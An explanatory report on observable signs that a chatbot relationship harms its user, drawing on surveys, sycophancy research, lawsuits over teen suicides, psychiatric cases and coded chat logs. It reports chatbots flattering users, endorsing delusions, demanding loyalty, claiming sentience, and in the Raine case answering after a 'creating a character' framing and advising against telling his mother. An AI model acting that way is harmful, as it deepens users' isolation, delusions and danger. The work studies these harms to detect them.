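# Observable signs that a chatbot relationship is harming the user

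## What counts as a harmful chatbot relationship, and what counts as a sign

A chatbot relationship is a continuing tie in which a person treats a conversational AI system as a friend, partner, confidant or counsellor. People formed attachments to scripted chatbots too, but large language models, which produce fluent, open-ended text, have made such ties much more common. A minority of users become dependent on the chatbot, grow more distressed as they use it, or develop false beliefs that it confirms. Researchers, companies and clinicians are trying to work out which of these cases an observer could recognise from the conversation.

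In an invented exchange, a user writes at 1:40 a.m. that she has told her sister she isn't coming on Sunday, and adds, "You're the only one who gets me." The chatbot replies that it is always there for her, that she deserves people who understand her, and that her sister never seems to have tried.

An observer can tell from this that the user has cancelled a visit, is awake late, and describes the chatbot as her only source of understanding. The chatbot has accepted her account and gone further by judging a woman it has heard about only from the user. The observer cannot tell whether the user cancelled because of the chatbot, because her sister is cruel to her, or because she works on Sundays. It is also unclear whether she writes this every night or wrote it once, or whether she means it, since she may be writing fiction. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026)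 examined 155 transcripts donated by users of companion apps (chatbot products built for friendship, romance or roleplay) and had to set aside 41 that consisted only of roleplay storytelling.

A marker is something observable in a conversation or in usage that someone proposes as a sign of harm. Some markers are stronger evidence than others, but none is proof. The user's remark that only the chatbot "gets" her is a user-side marker, and the chatbot's verdict on her sister is a model-side marker. Other signs appear only as changes over time, such as the remark becoming more frequent, the visits stopping, or the sessions running later into the night.

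### Companion apps and ordinary assistants

Replika and Character.AI are companion apps. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are general assistants, which people mostly use for information and work but can also confide in. Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) surveyed Americans who use language models for social, emotional or personal purposes. In the previous six months, 83% of them had used ChatGPT, though not necessarily for those purposes, and 8% had used Character.AI. Some had made the assistant into a character by giving it a name (19%) or customising its personality (16%). The *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026), prepared for Virginia's legislature, concludes that there is no policy benefit in separating "AI companions" from chatbots that happen to provide companionship. *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* (2025) predicted that using general assistants for companionship would become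 mainstream as companies made them more personalised.

The share of people who use chatbots for emotional support or companionship depends heavily on what the survey asks. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults for the Pew Research Center in February 2026 and found that about half used chatbots. One in ten used them for emotional support or advice, and 4% for companionship (Pew Research Center, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*). Among adults under 30, one in five used them for emotional support (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*). Elon University's figure from May 2026 is far higher, at 27% of adult internet users, but its list of qualifying purposes includes amusement. Two-thirds of the people it counted had used a chatbot to entertain themselves, while only 20% had turned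 to one when lonely. That 20% is about 5% of adult internet users, which is close to Pew's figure for companionship.

In Britain, the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* includes a representative survey of 2,028 people. A third had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year, 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Enock and Margetts's *Large Language Models in the UK* found that, among people who already used language models regularly, 31% turned to them for personal and emotional support. So roughly one adult in ten in both countries probably uses AI regularly for emotional purposes, and considerably fewer do so daily.

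Memory and constant availability help to explain why an assistant slides into this role. A system that draws on earlier conversations can ask how the job interview went. It also answers at twenty to two every night, which no friend does; one of Elon University's respondents valued that "there's always somebody there that wants to talk". Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026), in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, point out that the features that make chatbots good at support, among them responsiveness, personalisation and the absence of judgment, may also encourage dependence. Some users discover how much they rely on a chatbot only when it disappears. During one Character.AI outage the AI Security Institute recorded more than 30 times the usual hourly number of posts in a Reddit community for its users, and many posts during outages described anxiety, restlessness or lost sleep. (People who were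 untroubled had little reason to post.)

### Why chatbots agree so readily

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with and flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. The usual explanation involves a training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People pick the better of two responses, a second model learns to score responses by predicting those choices, and developers train the chatbot to produce responses that score well. If raters tend to prefer responses that agree with them, the score will favour agreement.

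Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on human feedback makes a model more sycophantic. They measure sycophancy as the average rate at which a model endorses a false belief revealed in the user's message. In their idealised account, training multiplies the original probability of each response by e^(βr), where r is the response's score and β is the strength of the training, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. With weak training, sycophancy rises when agreeing responses score higher on average than correcting ones. For example, if a model originally endorses a false belief in 4 responses out of 10, and training multiplies the probability of each agreeing response by 1.5 relative to a correcting one, agreement rises to 5 in 10. A model that almost never agreed to begin with would barely change, because this kind of training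 amplifies an existing tendency.

OpenAI has described something similar in a widely used product. An update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 made the model noticeably sycophantic, and OpenAI conceded in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In a fuller account, OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, alongside changes to memory and other features. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have caused the sycophancy.

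Recent work suggests that user approval is only part of the cause of sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models at successive stages of training. By the end of supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers before any preference training, the models already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy they had after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. On the benchmark closest to companionship, which scores personal advice for undue validation and for accepting the user's framing, the largest increase came during supervised fine-tuning, when scores rose from 41–53% to about 75–84%. These are small models, and none has had millions of people rating its replies, so the result does not rule out user feedback as a cause in the GPT-4o case.

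*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to reconcile some of the conflicting findings by separating two behaviours. The first, deferring to a claim in the prompt, appeared in every model before any assistant training. The second, dropping a stated answer when the user objects, was largely absent at that stage but present in every model afterwards. The second seems more worrying in a long relationship, where a user can keep objecting until the answer changes.

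### Reliance, overreliance and harm

Nguyen and colleagues define emotional reliance as the extent to which a person turns to an AI for emotional support and help managing feelings. They do not consider it a problem in itself. It becomes emotional overreliance when it is compulsive, exclusive or damaging to the user's own judgment. Research on decision aids has a fairly clear threshold for overreliance, which is that the person accepted a wrong answer from the machine. Comfort has no wrong answer of that sort, and nobody can say how many hours of it are too many. Nguyen and colleagues therefore define overreliance by how a person relies on the AI rather than how much, using 14 behaviours that a reader can look for in a transcript.

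Relational harm is a bad outcome that arises from the relationship with the chatbot, not from trouble the user merely tells it about. The distress of the user in the invented exchange is relational harm if it comes from an update that changed the chatbot's manner towards her, but not if she is grieving for her father and says so. Overreliance and relational harm can occur separately. A person may depend on a chatbot with no visible ill effect, and a single cruel reply can hurt somebody who does not depend on it.

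For the same reason, frequent use, affection and disclosure are poor evidence on their own. Suh and colleagues call use problematic only when someone struggles to control it and the rest of their life suffers as a result, and they warn that heavy use can remain purposeful and controlled. Affection is too common to show who is being harmed, since 31% of the people in Elon University's survey consider their chatbot a friend. In the same survey, 39% had told a chatbot things they would not tell other people. Someone who hides depression from their family may tell a chatbot about it as practice for telling a doctor, or instead of telling one, and the message would read the same in both cases.

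Chatbot use also has benefits. In Elon University's survey, 77% said they often or sometimes felt better after using AI, and 16% said they felt worse. Suh and colleagues cite experiments in which talking to an AI companion temporarily reduced loneliness. The effect on the general public looks small. Verasight's *For many users, AI chatbots don't affect loneliness* (2026) reports that, of 496 Americans surveyed, 10% said chatbots had eased their loneliness, 5% said chatbots had worsened it and 45% had noticed no change. Most of the rest had never used one. The survey answers are people's own impressions, and someone may feel better after each conversation while seeing their friends less and less.

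Three harms are worth tracking. Dependence means the user cannot easily stop, or relies on the chatbot for decisions they used to make without it or company they used to find elsewhere. Escalating distress means the user becomes more distressed over the course of the relationship. Many people open a chatbot because they are already upset, so a comparison with earlier weeks is much better evidence than one unhappy message. Harmful validation is agreement or praise from the chatbot that strengthens a false belief, a dangerous plan or withdrawal from other people.

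There is experimental evidence that users may not notice harmful validation. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that participants who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became less willing to repair it. They also trusted that model more, rated its responses higher and said they were more likely to return, so on this evidence a user's satisfaction is a bad guide to whether the advice was good. The sycophantic responses mentioned the other person in the conflict less often, which is a sign in the model's behavior that an observer could count.

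### How to judge a marker

Suppose a detector reads 200 conversations, of which 20 involve real harm. It raises 25 alarms, and 15 of them are right. Precision is the share of alarms that are right, here 15 of 25, or 60%. Recall is the share of real cases that the detector catches, here 15 of 20, or 75%. Raising one usually lowers the other. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to score from 0 to 10 how well each message fitted a description. It accepted a score of 7 for most descriptions but required 9 for those concerning harm, which led to fewer false alarms but more missed cases.

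The base rate is how common a condition is in the group being watched. In the example it is 20 in 200, or 10%. If the same detector is used on 2,000 conversations that also contain 20 harmful ones, the base rate is 1%. The detector still catches 15, but its false alarms rise from 10 to 110, and its precision falls from 60% to 12%. Nguyen and colleagues tested their detector on sets in which one message in five was a true case, and they caution that precision would differ at the much lower rates of ordinary conversation.

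These calculations all assume that someone knows which cases are real, and in practice that means people reading transcripts and agreeing. When a marker is rare, raw agreement makes their judgments look more reliable than they are. If two raters each flag 10 messages out of 100 and only 5 are the same, they still agree on 90 of the 100, mostly because neither flagged the other 85. Statistics such as Cohen's kappa correct for the agreement expected by chance, here 82%, and use a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. These two raters score 0.44. Moore and colleagues' human raters reached 0.613 with one another, and their language model reached 0.566 against the humans. Nguyen and colleagues used a related statistic, Krippendorff's alpha, and had a median of 0.76 across the markers for which they could calculate it. Their lowest score, 0.531, was for compulsive return to the chatbot, which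 is a problem because compulsion is a large part of what overreliance means.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Lawsuits, clinical notes and interviews start with a person who was harmed. They can show that an outcome is possible and describe the weeks before it in detail, but they lack a comparison group. Even if every harmed person had called the chatbot a friend, doing so would not by itself show that a user was being harmed, because nearly a third of Elon University's respondents also called it one.

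Chat logs show exactly what the user and the chatbot said. Moore and colleagues had 391,562 messages from 19 people whose logs came from users or relatives reporting psychological harm. That is a lot of detail about very few people, and it can't show how common such cases are. Logs donated by ordinary users are less skewed but often brief. Among the 63 donors in Nguyen and colleagues' sample whose files had usable timestamps, the median history covered less than three hours. Companies can count markers across everyone who uses their product, but they also choose the definitions, and their records cover only what happens in the app.

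A randomised trial can show that one kind of use causes a change, because participants are assigned to it at random, but trials tend to be short. Suh and colleagues followed up 114 people a year after a five-week experiment in which emotional use had increased attachment without a measurable rise in dependence. This kind of follow-up can test whether an early marker predicts a later problem, but it cannot establish cause. They also measured problematic use only at the end, so some participants may have had the problem from the start.

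Questionnaires and clinical screening can identify problems that seldom appear in a transcript, such as failed attempts to stop or neglected work, but only if the person has noticed them. Only 6% of Elon University's respondents said their chatbot at times discouraged them from talking with other people, and someone it had persuaded might well not describe it that way. Researchers can also pose as a vulnerable user, or have a model do so, and record how a chatbot responds. They can repeat this test on every new release, but it measures only the chatbot's behavior, not the user's.

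## Lawsuits, clinical case notes and interviews with people harmed

The best-known cases of harm come from lawsuits. A complaint gives only one side's account, and no trial has yet tested most of those described here. Complaints are still useful because they often quote dated messages, which are harder to dispute than claims about what caused a death. Two cases involving teenagers give some idea of which signs were visible beforehand and who could see them.

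### Sewell Setzer III

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Orlando, died by suicide on February 28, 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company behind Character.AI, its two founders and Google. In her *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship* (2024), she blames the design of the app, which the company advertised as "AIs that feel alive".

The earliest signs she describes were changes in Setzer's behavior offline. He began using the app in April 2023, and within a couple of months he had become withdrawn and quit his school basketball team. His parents sent him to a therapist late that year. Families can notice changes like these, but teenagers withdraw for many reasons.

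The signs in the chats were more specific. According to Tech Justice Law, which represents Setzer's parents, characters on the app sent him romantic messages and at least once urged him to stay "loyal" by not engaging with "other women". He told a character that he was having suicidal thoughts. The lawyers allege that this triggered no meaningful safeguard, and that the chatbot kept bringing up suicide and the idea of "shifting" between dimensions. In the final exchange, which Central Florida Public Media (2024) reproduced from the complaint, he told the character that he was coming home to her right away. His parents' lawyers say he died immediately after it told him to "come home".

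The demand for loyalty is probably the most useful of these markers. It appears in the chatbot's messages, so it can be recognised without guessing at Setzer's state of mind, and it put the chatbot in competition with his other relationships. The last messages are much harder to interpret. "Coming home" is an ordinary phrase, and a filter that scored each message separately would probably have let it through. The phrase is alarming only to a reader who knows about the suicidal thoughts and the talk of other dimensions.

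Garcia's lawyers argued that Character.AI had few, if any, ways to protect her son or to tell an adult about the conversations, according to Legal Reader's *Google and Character.AI Settle Wrongful Death Lawsuit with Florida Mother* (2026).

Character.AI argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output as speech. The judge rejected that argument and let most of the claims proceed, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. At that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to a legal wrong, so the ruling did not establish what happened. Google and Character.AI agreed to settle in January 2026, so no trial has established whether the chatbot contributed to Setzer's death.

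### Adam Raine

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August. Their *First Amended Complaint* quotes his conversations with ChatGPT at length, and the sequence below follows their account.

| Period | What Raine wrote | What ChatGPT wrote |
|---|---|---|
| September–October 2024 | Questions about homework, universities and driving rules | Answers, praise for his curiosity and offers to continue |
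| Late autumn 2024 | That he was lonely, and felt nothing after his grandmother and his dog died | An explanation of emotional numbness and an offer to talk more |
| December 2024 | That he found it calming to know suicide was possible | That many anxious people find solace in imagining an "escape hatch" |
| January–mid-March 2025 | Questions about suicide, including whether ChatGPT considered him suicidal | Information about methods, sometimes with crisis resources; later, that he was describing suicidal ideation |
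| March 22–27, 2025 | That he had made three attempts, that only ChatGPT knew, and that he wanted someone to notice | Thanks for his trust, help with hiding an injury, and advice against confiding in his mother |
| April 2025 | That he had hurt himself again; plans for his death; worry that his parents would blame themselves | Suggestions to get medical attention, discussion of the plans, and an offer to help write a suicide note |

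An observer could have concluded very little from the autumn messages, since plenty of people describe loneliness or grief to a chatbot. By March the evidence was much stronger. ChatGPT's memory held Raine's age and his description of it as his "primary lifeline". When he said he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother, it replied that his brother had "only met the version of you you let him see". Later he wrote that he wanted to leave evidence of his plans where someone would find it and stop him, and ChatGPT urged him not to. That reply is more serious than general warmth or flattery because it advised him against a way to be rescued.

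Roleplay makes transcripts harder to interpret, as it did with the donated conversations described earlier. In one exchange, ChatGPT at first gave crisis resources instead of answering a question about suicide, then answered after Raine said he was creating a character. Anyone who removed fiction from his history before looking for signs of harm might have removed that exchange too.

His parents also allege that his ChatGPT use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day in April. In March he was spending an average of 3.7 hours a day on it, often past 2 a.m. They attribute the increase to a change OpenAI made in February 2025 to its rules on conversations about suicide. The timing fits, but his distress was growing over the same weeks and could have caused the increase.

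OpenAI runs moderation software that scores messages for harmful content. According to the complaint, it flagged 377 of the messages for self-harm over about seven months, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. The flags became more frequent, rising from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week in April. Yet the last photograph Raine uploaded, of preparations for his death, scored 0%. The software detected explicit statements but missed the most dangerous item, whose meaning was obvious only in light of the earlier messages.

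According to the complaint, ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times and Raine mentioned it 213 times. This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because chatbot replies tend to be longer than the messages they answer. The count also doesn't separate encouragement from advice to get help, such as calling a suicide helpline.

Raine's parents allege that OpenAI never stopped a conversation, although it had the means to do so and to send messages for human review. OpenAI replied in court that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that his full chat history shows ChatGPT did not cause his death. It added that he had told the chatbot about recurring suicidal thoughts from several years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The two sides seem to agree that he had these earlier thoughts, since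 his parents' complaint quotes him as saying he had been suicidal since he was about 11, but they dispute whether ChatGPT made things worse.

OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) objects that the original complaint quoted selected portions of the chats that needed more context. OpenAI gave the court the transcripts under seal, and in December 2025 it said the family had chosen to keep only some of them sealed. The objection is fair, because lawyers choose the worst messages. But the complaint's account and OpenAI's could both be accurate. A chatbot can recommend a helpline and, later the same night, advise a boy not to talk to his mother, so counting referrals is a poor way to judge whether a conversation was safe.

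OpenAI has also acknowledged a problem with long conversations. On the day the Raines sued, it published a post, which they quote, explaining that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". The complaint also cites OpenAI's own test results for GPT-4o, the model Raine used. On requests for self-harm instructions it scored 100% when the test consisted of single prompts and 73.5% when it consisted of longer dialogues. (The two tests may have differed in difficulty as well as length.)

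In February 2026, the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order re* (2026) joined the Raine case with 11 others against OpenAI for coordinated handling, over the objection of Raine's father. Another judge appointed lead lawyers for the plaintiffs in August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) describes the families still pursuing OpenAI there at the start of December. Whether ChatGPT contributed to Raine's death remains legally unresolved.

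### What the later lawsuits allege

On November 6, 2025, seven more users or their families sued OpenAI. Four of the users had died: Amaurie Lacey (17), Zane Shamblin (23), Joe Ceccanti (48) and Joshua Enneking, whose age the plaintiffs' lawyers give as 26 in one place and 32 in another. Hannah Madden, Jacob Irwin and Allan Brooks survived and sued on their own behalf. In their petition to coordinate the cases, which is attached to the San Francisco Superior Court order, the lawyers say all seven users had "AI-related delusional disorder" and all except Brooks had suicidal thoughts.

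These labels are not diagnoses. The petition applies the same phrase about delusional disorder to Adam Raine, although the chats his parents quote are about suicide, not delusions. It then lists the features that supposedly fostered dependence in every case: memory for intimate details, human-like mannerisms, heightened sycophancy, pressure to continue the conversation, and availability at all hours. The Raine complaint and Garcia's (2025) testimony to the US Senate contain the same list in nearly the same words. Tech Justice Law helped prepare the original complaints in all these cases, so the repetition adds little independent support.

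The list also includes memory and constant availability, product features that unharmed users have too, so an observer could not use them to identify users in trouble. The petition ties all the cases to GPT-4o and to harms from April 2025 onward, and newer models may fail in different ways.

Several other suits allege that the chatbot confirmed users' delusions. The heirs of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman in Connecticut, claim that ChatGPT intensified her son's paranoid delusions and helped direct them at her before he killed her and himself, as Fortune (2025) reported. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to pause a separate federal suit over the same deaths, so it can proceed alongside the state litigation, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). A man with bipolar disorder alleges that he shared intense delusions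 with ChatGPT, and that it drove him deeper into them and encouraged him to attempt suicide, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*.

According to the *Complaint* (2026) in Doe v. OpenAI, people close to one user noticed that his beliefs were becoming detached from reality and urged him to get professional help. He asked GPT-4o whether they were right, and it allegedly assured him that he was a "level 10 in sanity". The user-side marker is that he asked the chatbot to overrule people who knew him, and the model-side marker is that it did so. An observer could recognise both markers without knowing whether his beliefs were true.

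OpenAI's automated system did flag this user, but for activity related to mass-casualty weapons, and it deactivated his account. The plaintiff alleges that the danger continued. Michigan Public (2026) reported another group of suits, in which families of people killed or injured in a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, accuse OpenAI of failing to report the shooter after a flag for planning gun violence. Those cases concern danger to other people more than a harmful relationship, but they are also about what the company did after a flag, which better detection would not have improved.

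In one 2026 lawsuit, a mother alleges that ChatGPT's design led to the suicide of her daughter, who had confided in it on the night she died (CBS News, *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*, 2026). In mid-October 2026, eight state attorneys general filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims. The states also say its chatbot encouraged paranoia and delusions, and they cite its sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI set out to make users dependent.

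The same week, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced suits on behalf of Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, over harm to mental health, and on behalf of the family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died. Habib's father told KQED that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son's sessions. He believes ChatGPT led Mathias to think that a person of his character was bound to suffer. Software could easily count repeated words like these, but the count would suggest harm only alongside the conclusion Mathias was drawing about himself, because a student writing an essay on Aristotle would use the same words at least as often.

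### Psychiatric case notes and a single-patient report

Clinical records come from people who aren't trying to win a lawsuit. Olsen and colleagues searched for mentions of chatbots in the electronic notes of a Danish psychiatric service with nearly 54,000 patients, then read the matching notes. They identified 38 patients whom chatbot use may have harmed. The problems included suicidal thoughts, eating disorders and worsening delusions.

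Dividing 38 by 54,000 does not give a rate of harm. A chatbot appears in a psychiatric note only if the patient mentions it or the clinician asks, and few clinicians would have thought to ask in the first years of ChatGPT, so the search probably missed cases. But these patients were already ill, and some would have become worse without a chatbot. The notes are good evidence that psychiatrists are seeing this problem in ordinary practice, but they seldom preserve what the chatbot wrote, so they can't usually show which messages came before it.

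Pierre and colleagues describe in detail a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis or mania who came to believe that she was communicating with her dead brother through a chatbot. In her chat logs, the chatbot validated and encouraged the belief and reassured her that she was not crazy. She recovered after a hospital stay and antipsychotic medication, then relapsed three months later.

The woman had also been taking a prescribed stimulant and sleeping very little, and either can contribute to psychosis. Before the relapse, she had stopped the antipsychotic, restarted the stimulant and kept using chatbots heavily. One case cannot show how much each of these factors contributed, but unlike the Danish notes, this one connects a clinical assessment to the actual messages.

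The reassurance in her logs closely resembles the verdict on sanity in Doe v. OpenAI. This similarity is more persuasive than the repetition among lawsuits because the two accounts came from different people with different purposes. Statements that the user is sane are also fairly easy to search for, but whether they are a warning sign depends on context. Someone with panic attacks may ask whether they are going mad, and "no" is usually the right answer. The same reassurance is worrying when the user has just described messages from the dead, or when relatives have asked them to see a doctor.

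### Interviews and forum posts

For *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals* (2026), Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues interviewed nine people who said they had been through a delusional spiral, a long exchange in which user and chatbot reinforce each other's implausible beliefs. All had used general-purpose chatbots. Many had started with practical tasks such as creative work and gradually moved into emotional support, roleplay or intensive collaboration.

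Their accounts shared a recurring pattern in which the person and the chatbot worked together on something complex, such as a technical project or an expansive theory, while the chatbot praised the work. Some people came to treat the chatbot as an "intellectual authority". Several began to believe it was sentient or alive, and some formed romantic attachments they had not been looking for. A detector that checked only for loneliness or declarations of love could miss such a person for weeks, because the early conversations would look like work.

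Some interviewees then acted on their beliefs by publicising work they had done with the chatbot, contacting outsiders or trying to obtain patents. They also lost sleep and money and strained their relationships. A plan to file a patent might well appear in a transcript, but a spouse would probably notice the sleeplessness and missing money first.

All nine participants were looking back on an experience they had already come to see as a spiral. Someone still in one would not have volunteered, and hindsight can make a gradual change seem more orderly than it was. The study also shares a researcher, Jared Moore, with the analysis of 19 people's chat logs in the next section, and both come from the same line of research at Stanford. Agreement between them is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated groups would be.

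Forum posts cover more people, including some who are happy with the chatbot. In a paper for the 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, researchers at Drexel University analysed 5,126 Reddit posts about using AI for emotional support or therapy. People wrote most positively when the AI helped them with a specific task or goal. Posts about companionship more often mentioned dependence or worsening symptoms.

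This suggests that what a person wants from the chatbot may matter as much as how warmly they write about it. But each post is a summary by someone who chose to write it, and the researchers could not check it against the conversation. Posts also cannot show whether chatbot use makes symptoms worse, because worsening symptoms may lead people to seek company from a chatbot.

### The missing comparison

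Evidence from people who were harmed can show, at least roughly, what share of them had a given marker. A warning system requires an estimate of how many people with that marker are later harmed, as a share of everyone who has it.

Raine went from using a chatbot for practical tasks to using it for emotional support, as did several of the people Yang and colleagues interviewed. According to Lindahl (2026), in *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship*, many users of general-purpose chatbots make the same move within a few days. If nearly all of them are fine, the change is almost useless as a warning sign. The lawsuits and interviews can't show whether they are, because they cover only people who were harmed.

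Some harmful cases are also missing from the public record. Raine's parents learned about his conversations only because they searched his devices after he died. A family that can't unlock a phone, or doesn't think to look, never sues. Lawyers select among the families who come to them, and a dramatic transcript makes a stronger case than a slow loss of friends. The public record therefore probably overrepresents suicide and severe delusions, and underrepresents ordinary dependence.

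Even so, some markers are less doubtful than others. Heavy use, loneliness and affection appear in these cases and in many harmless ones. But a chatbot that tells a suicidal boy not to confide in his mother has given bad advice whatever happens next, and a company could reasonably act on that message without knowing how often such advice ends in a death. The same is true when a chatbot sides with a deluded user against relatives who want him to see a doctor. A comparison group matters most for markers seen in the user, because the observer is using them to predict what will happen to that person.

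A team at Carnegie Mellon University is reading court filings from cases of alleged chatbot harm to trace how the interactions changed before they became serious. The team uses court filings partly because chatbot conversations are private, and researchers have nothing like the large datasets available for social media. They hope eventually to detect when an interaction is heading toward harm, and to alert the user or change how the chatbot responds.

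The team is also exploring conversations between chatbots and simulated users. In a simulation, researchers can keep the user's messages similar and change only how the chatbot behaves, a comparison that no lawsuit contains. They could test, for instance, whether a demand for loyalty makes the later conversation more exclusive. But a simulated user can't lose sleep or stop confiding in family, so researchers would still have to follow real people to find out whether the marker predicts harm.

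## Chat logs from people who became delusional

Moore and colleagues had much fuller records than legal complaints, which quote messages that lawyers chose. Their records contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, from 19 people who said chatbots had harmed them psychologically. Many of the 19 came from the Human Line Project, a support group for such people, and others had appeared in news stories. Allan Brooks, one of the plaintiffs who sued OpenAI in November 2025, helped the researchers find participants, and two of the researchers also worked on the interviews by Yang and colleagues. Some of the same people may therefore appear in the lawsuits, the interviews and the logs.

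Several of the conversations began with ordinary requests. One person discussed physics with a chatbot, accepted a mistaken explanation, concluded that they had invented a way to see the future, and decided to notify space agencies. Another asked for career advice and later planned a wedding with a character the chatbot was playing. A third was writing a screenplay and fell in love with one of its characters after the chatbot wrote love letters as that character. One participant died by suicide, according to Stanford HAI's *AI’s ‘Delusional Spirals’ (and What to Do About Them)* (2026). Discarding the fictional exchanges would hide how the screenwriter's attachment started. Discarding fiction is a risk in Adam Raine's case too.

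The 19 logs differ enormously in size. One person supplied 121,415 messages, or 31% of the total, while five people supplied a single conversation each. Only four gave their age and sex: three men and a woman, aged between 30 and 55. The study therefore offers little help with teenagers such as Adam Raine. Where the researchers knew which model had been in use, it was GPT-4o for 81% of messages and GPT-5 for 11.8%. GPT-5 also produced sycophantic and delusional messages, but too few people had used it for a proper comparison. (In a later test, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *DelusionEval*, replayed parts of these logs to newer models.)

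### The 28 codes

A code is a short definition of one behavior, which a rater marks as present or absent in a single message. Moore and colleagues wrote 10 codes for the user's messages and 18 for the chatbot's, grouped into five families. The examples below paraphrase messages from the logs.

| Family | What the codes cover | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | The chatbot praises the user, restates the user's points, says others admire the user, gives the user's ideas grand significance, or explains away contrary evidence | The chatbot says that an idea the user has just described could be worth billions |
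| Relationship | Either side expresses romantic interest or friendship, or the chatbot claims a bond that nobody else has with the user | The user thanks the chatbot for being a wonderful lab partner |
| Delusional content | Either side endorses an impossible belief, turns to mystical themes or treats the chatbot as sentient; the chatbot claims abilities it lacks | The user describes the chat as a conversation between two sentient beings |
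| Self-harm and violence | The user expresses suicidal or violent thoughts; the chatbot discourages them, encourages them or validates the feelings behind them | The user writes that they are too sad to want to be here |
| Mental health | The user describes isolation or mentions a diagnosis | The user feels that no doctor, or anyone else, is listening |

A user's thinking counted as delusional only if they appeared to sincerely believe something impossible or extremely implausible. Jokes, stories and hypothetical cases did not count, and neither did common beliefs such as astrology or the major religions.

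A language model applied the codes using only the message being coded and the three before it. It could therefore have mistaken some long-running fiction for belief, for example if a user introduced a "prophet" as a character in message 12 and was still writing about the prophet in message 900.

### How common the behaviors were, and how well the model recognised them

Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. Chatbots were sycophantic in more than 70% of theirs, gave the user or the user's ideas grand significance in 37.5%, and presented themselves as sentient in 21.2%. The percentages for individual codes are averages of each participant's rate, so a person with 100,000 messages counts the same as a person with 1,000.

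Averaging participants' rates instead of pooling all their messages makes a large difference for romance. Chatbots sent 45,086 romantic messages, about a fifth of their total, but the average participant's rate was 9.1% because the romance was concentrated in some of the longest logs. Delusional content was spread more evenly. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) pooled almost the same messages and reported a 15.3% rate of delusional user messages.

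The researchers checked the model on 20 messages for each code, ten that it had flagged and ten chosen at random. Three people rated each message, and the model agreed with the majority on 77.9% of the messages. Overall agreement was moderate (kappa = .566), but it varied widely between codes.

| Code | Average share of messages | Flags that most human raters confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot implies it is sentient | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |
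| Chatbot expresses romantic interest | 9.1% | 11 of 12 |
| User expresses isolation | 1.6% | 9 of 10 |
| Chatbot endorses a delusion | 29.4% | 9 of 12 |
| User endorses a delusion | 15.5% | 8 of 12 |
| Chatbot claims a unique bond | 7.7% | 7 of 11 |
| Chatbot ascribes grand significance | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Chatbot expresses friendship | 10.8% | 1 of 6 |

(Some rows have more than ten flags because the model had also flagged some of the random messages.)

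The figure for sentience looks solid, but the 37.5% for grand significance may be far too high. If only four flags in 13 are right, the true rate would be closer to 12%. Thirteen messages are too few to settle the matter, but the human raters also barely agreed with one another about this code (kappa .167), so people evidently differ on when encouragement becomes grandeur. Moore told Stanford HAI that the hallmarks of a delusional spiral are a chatbot that encourages grandeur and uses affectionate language, and a person who mistakes it for a sentient being. Encouragement of grandeur, at least, will be hard to measure until someone defines it better.

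The model identified expressions of isolation accurately. Although 16 of the 19 people expressed isolation at least five times, it appeared in fewer than 2% of user messages, so someone reading a short sample of a log could easily miss it.

The model did worse on randomly selected messages. It flagged 49 of the 280, and a majority of the human raters confirmed only 19 of those. The behaviors it was meant to detect were unusually common in these logs, so false alarms would probably make up a larger share of its flags in ordinary conversations.

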